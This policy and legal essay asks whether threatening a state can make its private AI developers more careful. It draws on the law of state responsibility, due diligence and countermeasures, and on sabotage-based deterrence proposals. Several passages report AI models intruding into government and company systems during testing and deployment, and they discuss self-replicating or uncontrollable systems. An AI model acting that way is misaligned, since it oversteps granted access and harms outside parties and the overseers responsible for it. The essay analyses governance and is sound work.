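# Whether a threatened state can pass deterrence pressure on to its domestic AI developers

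## What has to happen for a threat against a state to reach an AI developer?

Governments have begun to discuss red lines for artificial intelligence, which are stated limits on how an AI system may behave or how people may use one. A state that wants others to respect a red line can try deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to punish violations so that others choose not to commit them. The usual alternative, deterrence by denial, makes the act physically hard to carry out. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, and the government being threatened controls the missiles. Governments usually don't have that control over AI, because private companies train most of the strongest models. The threatening state would therefore be pressuring the developer's home state, which has legal authority over the company, in order to change the developer's conduct.

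A crossing occurs when an AI system does what a red line forbids without any government ordering it. When news broke in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that AI systems might now cause hostile actions without a political decision. A foreign threat against Washington could have prevented such an incident only if Washington had responded by making OpenAI more careful.

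### The chain from threat to developer

For a threat against a state to reach an AI developer, five things have to happen in order. First, the home state believes the threat. Second, someone notices that a system has crossed the line and identifies whose system it was. Third, the home state expects to be penalized for the crossing. Fourth, it acts on the developer. Fifth, the developer changes what it does in a way that makes a crossing less likely. These steps have to work through expectations, because deterrence has already failed if anyone has to impose the penalty. If each step held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three.

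For a threat to reach a developer, the home state must believe that it will suffer if a developer crosses the red line and that it will be left alone if none does. The second belief is easy to undermine. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China for reasons of its own, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new curbs in November. A penalty that comes regardless of what Chinese companies do gives Beijing no reason to restrain them.

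It may be easy to notice that a line has been crossed when a government's servers go down, but it is harder to find out whose model was responsible. Much of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 came from the developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from a legal research institute, lists several: Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into real third-party systems during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. If a foreign state penalized each such incident, the company and its government would both have a reason to keep quiet about the next one. And if the threatening state often blames the wrong country, a home state with careful developers is punished about as much as one with careless developers, so it benefits less from their care.

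The third link, the home state's expectation that it will suffer the penalty, breaks when the state thinks it can retaliate or find a way around the penalty. Officials can give less weight to a sanction if they expect traders to evade it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says that coercive trade tools such as tariffs have been defeated in US-China relations, and warns that time to agree on AI safety rules is running out as commercial networks expand.

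Next, the home state has to act. In economists' terms, the threatened government is a principal, which wants something done, and the developer is an agent, which acts for the principal or under its authority but has its own interests and information. The government now wants no crossings, because it would be penalized for them. But the developer knows far more about its own models than any ministry does, profits from moving quickly, and bears none of the foreign penalty unless its government finds a way to pass some of it on.

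A government can respond by supervising developers in advance, through licensing, audits or testing models before release, or by penalising them afterwards, with fines, liability or prosecution. Supervision can work on a company whose managers have never heard of the foreign threat, but it needs inspectors who know what to look for. Penalties depend less on inspectors, but the company has to expect the penalty and have enough to lose. How well penalties work depends on pass-through, the share of the home state's expected foreign penalty for a crossing that reaches the developer as an expected loss. Either approach fails if the government lacks the legal powers or staff to restrain its developers, or if it is unwilling to restrain them because it values their lead over foreign rivals more than it fears the foreign penalty.

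The last step is the developer's response, and good intentions may not be enough to secure it. LawAI believes that no one knows how to keep humans reliably in control of the most capable systems. If so, a company under pressure can't solve the problem just by spending more on precautions, as a shipowner can by buying a double hull. It can slow down, which is much more expensive, or move to a country with laxer rules.

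Developers also become more careful for reasons unrelated to foreign threats, which makes it harder to tell whether a threat worked. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a published safety report. Within weeks, Tencent had issued an 81-page system card (a public account of a model's abilities and risks) that included outside evaluations, and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Thorbecke credits the debate abroad and growing pressure at home, so on that account the companies acted without any foreign government having threatened Beijing.

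### What states have agreed so far

The most prominent demand for red lines comes from outside government. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, run by two non-profit groups, asks states to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, with the press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) counted more than 200 signatories that week, and the list has since passed 300. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers, as well as senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, but their signatures do not bind any state.

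The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Whether a red line covers a use or a behaviour affects how pressure on a state reaches developers. A typical red line on use would forbid letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A government can keep that promise on its own because it commands the weapons. A red line on behaviour might forbid systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or systems that nobody can shut down once control is lost. The developer controls whether such systems are built, so the government can keep its promise only by governing the developer.

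The campaign's organisers combine both of the government's options for enforcement. They want each state to write the agreement into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties for violations, while an international body checks compliance. They also want a treaty so that companies can't escape by moving to a less strict jurisdiction. Their account of enforcement leaves out what other states would do to a government that signed and then didn't punish its companies for violations, which is where a threat between states would apply.

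The United States and China have gone less far. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in a brief, non-binding statement that a human being should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their governments held a first dialogue on AI just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The visit produced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the White House calls it "super intelligence"), with the next round due by November. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), a wire story carried by ABC News, adds that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications.

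An incident channel could strengthen the second link in the chain, because a government that gets a call about a rogue model can help trace it. How much the channel helps depends on which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither was clear.

Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders agreed that humans should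 always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Like the red line from Lima, this one limits how AI is used, and each government could honour it without asking anything of a private developer. The same week, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules in principle.

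None of these accounts mentions a penalty, or a threat by one state against another over a private developer's AI. This is only weak evidence that no such threat has been made, because governments can deliver warnings in private and the published summaries of both summits contain only a line or two about AI. But a threat that companies and their regulators don't know about can do little to change their behavior. The chip curbs are the closest thing to an active penalty between the two countries, and the reports of the talks don't link them to the crossing of any red line.

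### Sabotaging the project

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI skips most of the chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, without trying to stop it. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of such a system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. The paper therefore expects other states to spy on the project and disable it when it comes too close. Its ladder of escalation begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or model weights. It then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then to physical strikes, and finally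 to wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI.

On all but the top rung, the home government's attitude makes no difference. An attacker who corrupts a training run stops it whether or not the government cared about it, and the company bears the loss directly. This may also be why MAIM's defenders can accept imprecise red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying the exact threshold, and that no rival seems keen to find it. Intelligence agencies can work with this ambiguity more easily than a regulator drafting licence conditions can, although Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that much of the law relies on words like "reasonable".

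The top rung, a threat to non-AI assets, is different because it is ordinary punishment of a state and has to pass down the whole chain. The same is true of the more orderly version of MAIM that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for, in which the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A government that agrees to inspections must then get foreign inspectors, or their AI tools, into data centres that private companies own.

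In the paper's deterrence chapter, the deterred party is always a state, and private companies are mainly targets. According to the chapter, spying on most of them would take only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Yet the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Their evidence that it is coming is that most frontier companies are planning for it, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. They don't discuss whether a company's managers would drop such a plan for fear of foreign sabotage.

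Some of MAIM's critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so a state bent on superintelligence might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. The objection seems weaker for a company than for a state, because a company that stops early keeps the billions it would have spent on the data centre. Still, the objection is a reason someone might want to punish the home state as well, so that it loses more than the project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be unreliable and the attacker hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither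 reliable retaliation nor an identifiable attacker, since states would strike before the dangerous system exists.

That relies heavily on intelligence, a weakness that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines. At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some across many sites, and counting chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and the Trump administrations with its R1 model in January 2025. Missing a breakthrough could let a rival become dominant, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on, say, a harmless cloud-computing project. The article treats private companies as a surveillance problem, one that is harder in China. American developers have lax security, while leading Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate and have close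 ties to a government that they must assist on request. Those ties might make it easier for Beijing than for Washington to pass foreign pressure on to its companies, if Beijing wanted to.

### Using trade against the state

Trade measures can't by themselves stop a training run for which the developer already has the chips, so the home government has to act. The LawAI article starts from a conflict between two American aims, holding back Chinese AI by restricting chips (which it calls "throttling") and getting China to agree to slow down. If the two countries banned the use of AI to automate AI research while the United States kept its chip curbs, China would lose its best chance of catching up, which is better algorithms, and would stay short of computing power, so it would do better to refuse. LawAI therefore proposes that China accept the ban in exchange for access to the world's chips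 on equal terms with the United States. It cites as precedent the Cold War arms treaties, which gave both sides roughly equal numbers of warheads, and concedes that parity with China will meet significant resistance in the United States.

This is a bargain backed by leverage, and it doesn't include punishment after a line is crossed. Washington could presumably restore the curbs if China broke the deal, but chips already delivered would keep working, so the threat would weaken as shipments added up. LawAI treats American labs as willing to slow down, but only if both governments agree to pace development. It leaves open how either government would deal with a lab that complied in public and cheated in private.

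A proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong comes closer to punishment in the strict sense. A coalition of states would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. It would then escalate against holdouts, from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes to full economic isolation. The aim is to push governments into a verification system that most states have not yet joined. Limits on imported services would reduce a developer's revenue without any help from its government, which seems to bypass the fourth link. But they would affect every developer in the country, careful or reckless, so a company would have good reason to lobby its government to join the coalition and little reason to improve its own conduct in the meantime.

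*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would use both kinds of pressure in turn. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states may use sanctions and asset restrictions to prevent others from developing superintelligence. If those fail, Article XII recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities themselves. A home government would thus have a chance to rein in its own companies before foreign states attacked their data centres. Abecassis, one of the critics of MAIM whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that sabotage alone would hurt a determined rival too little.

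## Is a state legally responsible for what its private AI developers do?

A government facing punishment over an AI crossing can argue in its defence that a private company did it, and international law mostly accepts that defence. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states because they follow it as law.

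A state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own (attribution) and breaks one of its international obligations. In its commentary, the Commission considered attributing to a state everything its citizens and companies do. It rejected the idea to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. OpenAI's conduct is therefore not attributable to the United States merely because the company is incorporated there.

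### When private conduct counts as the state's own

Article 5 covers bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include private security firms that run prisons and airlines with delegated immigration powers. A railway company with police powers acts for the state only when it uses those powers, not when it sells tickets. Training and selling AI models is much closer to selling tickets than to policing. If a law gave an AI developer the power to decide visa applications, for example, Article 5 would cover only those decisions.

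Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Kubo Mačák, writing about cyber operations, treats these as three separate tests, and the Commission agrees that meeting one is enough. The leading case on control is Nicaragua v. United States, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1986. The United States had financed and supplied the contra rebels, but the Court refused to attribute all of their conduct to it, because that would have required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal trying war crimes in the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of overall control, but the Court kept its own test in 2007.

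A defence contract therefore doesn't by itself make a developer's conduct the state's. Suppose a ministry buys a developer's model to plan its logistics, and the same model breaks into a foreign hospital during one of the company's own tests. The ministry neither ordered nor ran the test, so the contract doesn't make the state responsible. If the ministry had hired the company to break into the hospital, the intrusion would be the state's act. The case is harder if the ministry hires the company to test the ministry's own defences and the model enters a foreign system. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally take on the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The Commission would ask whether the intrusion was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation,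 it is responsible even if the contractor ignored particular instructions.

If the ministry's own staff operate the model, the state is responsible for their conduct under Article 7, even when they exceed their authority. A court would probably treat the model as the staff's instrument, in which case arguing that the model did not follow instructions would be a poor defence.

State ownership alone doesn't make a company's actions attributable to the state either. When Iran's state oil company seized property, a tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. A tribunal would presumably treat a Chinese developer with state investors, or with a legal duty to assist the government on request, the same way unless someone could show that the government had requested the developer's actions.

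Finally, under Article 11 a state can become responsible for private conduct afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it. Verbal approval alone isn't normally enough. A government would come much closer to adoption if it took over files that a developer's model had stolen from a foreign ministry and announced that it would keep them as leverage. Under these rules, the intrusion into Australian government servers would be an act of the United States only if the US government had ordered it, controlled it or later adopted it.

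Under these rules, the more closely a government directs its developers, the more of their conduct counts as its own. Attribution by itself therefore gives a cautious government a reason to keep its distance. A threatening state wants that government to get involved, so it has to rely on a different obligation, one that a government can breach by failing to act.

### The duty to prevent harm by others

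That obligation is due diligence, a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. The state is responsible for its own failure to act, but the private conduct is not attributed to it. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) traces the modern concept to nineteenth- and early twentieth-century arbitrations, including the *Alabama* claims of 1872.

The *Alabama* was a warship that a private shipyard near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats warned London about the ship before it sailed in 1862, but the British government acted too late to stop it. Britain argued that its domestic law gave it too little power over shipbuilders. The arbitrators rejected this argument and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships. The International Law Commission cites the case for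 the rule that a state can't use its own law as an excuse. Under that rule, a home state could not defend itself by saying its legislature had never passed an AI statute. Parliament tightened the law on shipbuilders in 1870, while the American claims were pending. Among the old cases, this is about the closest example of a government passing a foreign demand on to a private industry.

The Trail Smelter arbitrators dealt more directly with a private polluter. A Canadian company's smelter in British Columbia sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State. Canada could regulate the plant and knew about the problem, since a 1931 report, reprinted by the United Nations, had recommended compensation and a reduction in the fumes. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Its final award, published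 in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set rules for controlling the plant's future emissions.

Trail Smelter is a better precedent for a threatening state than most, because the pressure on Canada resulted in concrete operating limits for the company. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and everyone knew where the smoke came from. The tribunal also limited a state's responsibility to cases of serious injury established by clear and convincing evidence. Evidence about an AI intrusion routed through rented servers in several countries might not meet that standard for years, if ever.

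In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for mine explosions in its waters, although the Court never established who had laid the mines. Two British destroyers had struck them in October 1946, with serious loss of life. The Court inferred from circumstantial evidence, chiefly Albania's watch on the strait, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. It held Albania responsible because Albania could have warned approaching ships and did not. According to a summary by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), the obligation to warn rested partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states.

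It would be harder to infer that a government knew about a danger in a data centre. Albania's lookouts could see the strait, whereas a government can host a training run for months without knowing what the model can do. Its knowledge would be easy to prove if it had tested the model before release or if the developer had reported an escape, which might tempt a government to avoid finding out.

Tehran Hostages is the clearest example of the duty. When militants seized the American embassy on 4 November 1979, the Iranian authorities knew of the danger because the embassy had called for help. They had the means to respond, having restored order there after an attack in February, but did nothing effective. In 1980 the Court held that the seizure was private conduct but that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy. The continuing detention of the hostages became Iran's own act once Ayatollah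 Khomeini approved the occupation and the state decided to maintain it. A government that defends its developer after a crossing therefore risks making the developer's conduct its own if it approves that conduct and decides to let it continue.

A state's duty to prevent can arise from its influence over others as well as from its control of territory. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court considered the murder of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had paid and supplied those forces but did not have effective control of the killings, so the Court did not attribute the genocide to it. But Serbia must have been aware of a serious risk, and it had more influence over the killers than any other government had. The Court found that Serbia had done nothing to use that influence and had therefore breached its duty to prevent genocide.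 Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian action would have stopped the killings.

This seems to help a threatening state, since nobody can prove that an extra inspection would have stopped a particular model. But the Court awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted it. The Court also said that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting out a general law of prevention. Still, the judgment suggests that a government cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to look, because Serbia's duty began when it learned of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. After the intrusions that Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026, few home states could say that the risk was unforeseeable.

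The Court applied similar reasoning to an entire industry in its climate advisory opinion of July 2025. It said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The emissions themselves are not attributed to the state. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea reasoned similarly about flag states and fishing vessels in 2015. Licensing and subsidising fossil fuels can also count against a government, and a similar argument might apply to governments that subsidise data centres but do not supervise AI developers.

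The opinion is advisory, and the analogy to AI is imperfect. The Court asked for stringent diligence partly because governments had already accepted a large body of climate science on the harm emissions do. There is no comparable agreement on what a frontier model might do or which precautions would work. A home state could adopt modest reporting rules and argue, with some plausibility, that they were reasonable given the evidence it had.

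### Does the duty apply in cyberspace?

Many of the crossings that worry governments would take place over computer networks, where states disagree about whether due diligence binds them. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, but called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations written by independent experts, concludes that a binding rule already exists for operations that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences for them.

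Coco and de Souza Dias count at least four governments that have expressed scepticism about a binding rule: Argentina, Israel, the United Kingdom and, less clearly, New Zealand. The American position probably matters more for frontier AI. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation. In *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, Kreuzer (2024) sees growing support for the rule, but also pushback from states that fear over-securitization and from states that doubt they can comply. He observes that technologically powerful states have tended to wait and see.

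Coco and de Souza Dias think the debate over a special cyber rule is misplaced, because general international law applies online unless states have agreed otherwise, and it already contains several duties to protect. These include the Corfu Channel rule and the duty, derived from Trail Smelter, to prevent significant cross-border harm even from lawful activities. States must also protect human rights within their jurisdiction and, in wartime, respect humanitarian law. On this view, a government that has never accepted "cyber due diligence" may still breach international law if it ignores a developer whose models keep breaking into foreign systems.

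This seems right, but the older duties also have limits. When the International Law Commission drafted separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, it confined them to harm through physical consequences. That would include a model that shuts down a power station but might exclude one that copies a ministry's files. The UN norm covers "internationally wrongful acts", a term for breaches by states. Private companies don't normally commit these, so a crossing that no government ordered may fall outside the norm's wording. And most of the *Tallinn* experts understood their rule as a duty to stop harmful operations that are under way or about to begin, not as a general duty to prevent them in advance. For a deterrent threat to work, the home state has to act long before an operation is about to begin.

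### Is there already a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the bolder claim that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, whether or not any state has agreed to a red line. They argue that the size of this risk is unknown but not zero, and they apply the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. The principle comes mainly from environmental law, but they contend that it has become a general principle of international law and extends to any existential risk. They base the obligation to act on human rights law, because the right to life requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

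If Druzin and colleagues are right, a threatening state could accuse a home state of a breach without waiting for a treaty. But their argument depends heavily on the status of the precautionary principle, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact legal contours. The climate opinion helps them somewhat because the Court treated precaution as part of due diligence, but it did so for a well-established threat, not one whose existence experts dispute.

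A state owes human rights duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction, and in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend them to people abroad whom a state's emissions might harm. This limit matters a great deal for lesser disasters that happen only abroad, which are the ones a foreign government is most likely to make threats over, though it may not matter much for extinction, because a government that fails to prevent extinction also fails its own citizens. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so it could also dispute how far the treaty's right to life binds it.

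Another objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made for years, is that precaution carries risks too. A government could say that slowing AI would delay medical advances and that people would die as a result. One can answer that extinction, unlike a delay in medicine, is irreversible, but this turns the legal duty into a weighing of risks, and courts usually give governments wide latitude in how they weigh risks. Even a state that accepted the whole argument could claim that fairly light regulation fulfilled its duty.

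### How space law removes the defence

States have agreed once to answer directly for a private industry, in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes them internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise private space activities. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies.

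Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a government can't excuse a company's breach of the treaty by showing that it took reasonable care. Lawyers disagree about how much further the article goes. Some read it as making everything a private operator does in space legally an act of its state, while others think the state is responsible only when the operator's conduct conflicts with the treaty's own rules. A separate 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the Earth's surface without proof of fault. Economists disagree about when this kind of strict liability makes firms more careful than liability for negligence does, but it is easier for injured states to use.

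States have passed some of this exposure on to private operators. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986, for example, required operators to indemnify the government against such claims, originally without limit. Supervision can still fail, as it did in 2018, when the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The company later paid $900,000 to settle the matter.

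AI has no equivalent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that debates about AI liability remain mostly within national legal systems, even though the harms can easily cross borders. When an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had wrongly implicated him in a bribery scandal, even that small claim raised questions about which country's courts and laws would apply.

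A red-lines treaty could borrow the language of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, making each home state responsible for any red line its developers cross and requiring it to license them in advance. Governments would probably find this harder to accept than they did in 1967. Private space activity hardly existed then, so the promise committed them to little, whereas a promise about AI would cover some of the world's most valuable companies. Launches are also few and easy to see, unlike dangerous experiments inside a data centre.

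### What an injured state may do

Suppose a home state ignored repeated warnings about a developer, and one of the developer's models then damaged a foreign power grid. The injured state could ask for reparation, but it might have no court to go to, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The injured state may instead take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that international law permits against a state in breach. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that in Tehran Hostages the Court acknowledged America's right to use them against Iran.

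Countermeasures are subject to strict conditions. The injured state must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It can't use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it should choose reversible measures. Under Article 49, it may take countermeasures only to induce the home state to stop its breach and make reparation. It must end them once the home state has done both. If the injured state was wrong about the breach, its countermeasures are themselves unlawful. This is a serious risk when the alleged breach is inadequate supervision, which outsiders can barely observe.

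The measures must also be proportionate. The International Law Commission's *Article 51. Proportionality* requires them to be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake. They don't have to match the injury exactly. When France blocked a change of aircraft in London on Pan Am's flights from the American West Coast, the United States suspended all Air France flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators found this acceptable although the French carriers may have lost more. But when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project in breach of a treaty, the Court held the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

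The injured state could target the home state's AI industry, for instance by suspending a trade commitment and closing its own market to the industry's services. The International Law Commission accepts, in its commentary on Article 49, that companies may lose business or even go bankrupt as a side effect. But other treaties may protect the companies. Mexico defended a tax as a way to make the United States comply with the North American trade agreement, but a tribunal rejected the defence because Mexico could have pursued the same aim without impairing the agreement's protections for investors.

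Countermeasures are not punishment in the deterrence theorist's sense. A deterrent threat works partly because the penalty will follow even if the offender apologises and pays compensation, and the penalty may have to exceed the harm to make up for undetected violations. A countermeasure has to stop when the offender complies, and it can't be increased to cover undetected violations. The International Law Commission regards a clearly disproportionate measure as a sign that the state aimed to punish, which is unlawful. One speaker in a Commission debate found this unrealistic, since injured states may well use countermeasures to punish for political or economic reasons. The prospect of countermeasures can still deter, though Kreuzer gives them only a limited role in enforcing the duty to prevent cyber harm.

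Pre-emptive sabotage of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues expect would be hard to justify as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already happened. The attacker would need another justification, such as self-defence against an armed attack or a plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it. The Court rejected self-help as a justification in the Corfu Channel case. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence, and the Court held unanimously that this violated Albanian sovereignty.

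A further problem is that a red line can be crossed without injuring any particular state. If a model copies itself without authorisation and its developer contains it, every government may have reason to worry, but none has suffered damage. Under Article 48, any state can invoke another's responsibility for breaching an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, and parties to a red-lines treaty could write a similar right into it. They could then demand an end to the breach and guarantees against repetition. In 2001 the Commission left open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures, calling the practice embryonic. Governments have since disagreed about such countermeasures in response to cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia argued that allies could join in collective countermeasures, and France rejected the idea.

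A threatening state that wants to punish therefore has a simpler option in retorsion, which is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation, such as cutting off voluntary aid, restricting diplomatic contacts or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. Retorsion doesn't require a prior breach or have to be proportionate, and the Articles don't regulate its motive. A government may refuse to sell chips to a country whose developers have crossed a red line, if it never promised to sell them. But it has no legal duty to resume sales once the home state brings its developers under control, so the home state has no legal assurance that restraint will be rewarded.

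## When does penalising a government make private firms more careful?

A foreign penalty for a crossing can easily leave the company responsible unharmed. If the threatening state imposes tariffs, the home state's exporters lose sales and its government loses revenue and perhaps votes, but the AI developer may lose nothing until its government acts. Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of indirect punishment for decades, mostly outside AI, in cases such as employers who pay for their drivers' accidents and empires that held frontier chiefs responsible for raids.

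### Punishing whoever can control the wrongdoer

Ancient societies often punished a whole group for one member's crime. The law has since moved towards individual responsibility, although Miceli's *Collective Responsibility* counts an employer's liability for its employees as a remnant of the older practice. In 2003 the legal scholar Daryl Levinson defended group punishment on the practical ground that the threat of a sanction gives members a reason to identify, watch and restrain the wrongdoer. He argued that members only have to be well placed to do this and don't have to share the guilt.

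A home government usually fits that description better than a foreign one, because it can demand a developer's documents, question its staff and take it to court. The exporters who would pay the tariff don't fit it, because they can only lobby their government, and they will do so only if they expect that reining in the developer would end the tariff.

Critics of collective sanctions, such as the law professor George Fletcher, doubt that their usefulness makes them just. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023), an economic analysis in which the enforcer can choose how large a group to punish, explains the logic of group punishment without recommending it. It warns that enforcers often act out of self-interest or bigotry. A state that already wants to weaken a rival's industry has a similar motive to punish more widely than deterrence requires.

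Posner and Sykes (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, compare a state to an employer. When a company's truck driver injures someone, the victim can usually sue the company as well as the driver, under a rule called vicarious liability. They begin with the conditions under which this rule makes no difference: the driver can pay any judgment, the victim can always sue the driver and collect, and the driver and the company can shift the cost between them by contract for free. The driver and the company will then agree on the same division of the cost, whichever of them is legally liable.

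For AI developers, these conditions mostly do not hold. A developer could probably pay for a hospital's lost files, but perhaps not for a long national blackout. A foreign victim may win a judgment at home and be unable to collect it in the developer's country. The home state can shift its losses onto the company by law, without a contract, but passing a law takes considerable effort. So it can matter a good deal whether the state is held responsible for harm the developer causes.

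Whether penalising a government makes private firms more careful depends mainly on whether the government can monitor them. An employer who can easily check that drivers take a precaution can dismiss those who don't. But a homeowner generally isn't liable when a plumber they hired carelessly floods the house next door, because most homeowners couldn't judge the work and the plumber often has a business with its own assets. Posner and Sykes conclude that the case for making a state responsible is weak wherever monitoring is unlikely to happen or to work.

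A government dealing with a frontier developer looks more like the homeowner than the trucking company. It didn't train the developer's staff and may not know which precautions matter. But unlike a homeowner, it can hire experts, require access and close the business, so it has some choice about how much it knows.

Posner and Sykes accept the general legal rule that states don't answer for everything their citizens do, because states have too little control over them. But they would penalise a state for neglecting the controls it does have. In the 1920s a tribunal heard an American claim against Mexico over a mine superintendent whom a former employee had murdered in front of many witnesses. The police took more than an hour to assemble a mounted posse, which failed to catch the killer, although he was on foot. He went on living nearby. The tribunal held Mexico liable for failing to prosecute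 him, and Posner and Sykes think it was right, because other potential murderers would notice if nobody pursued this one.

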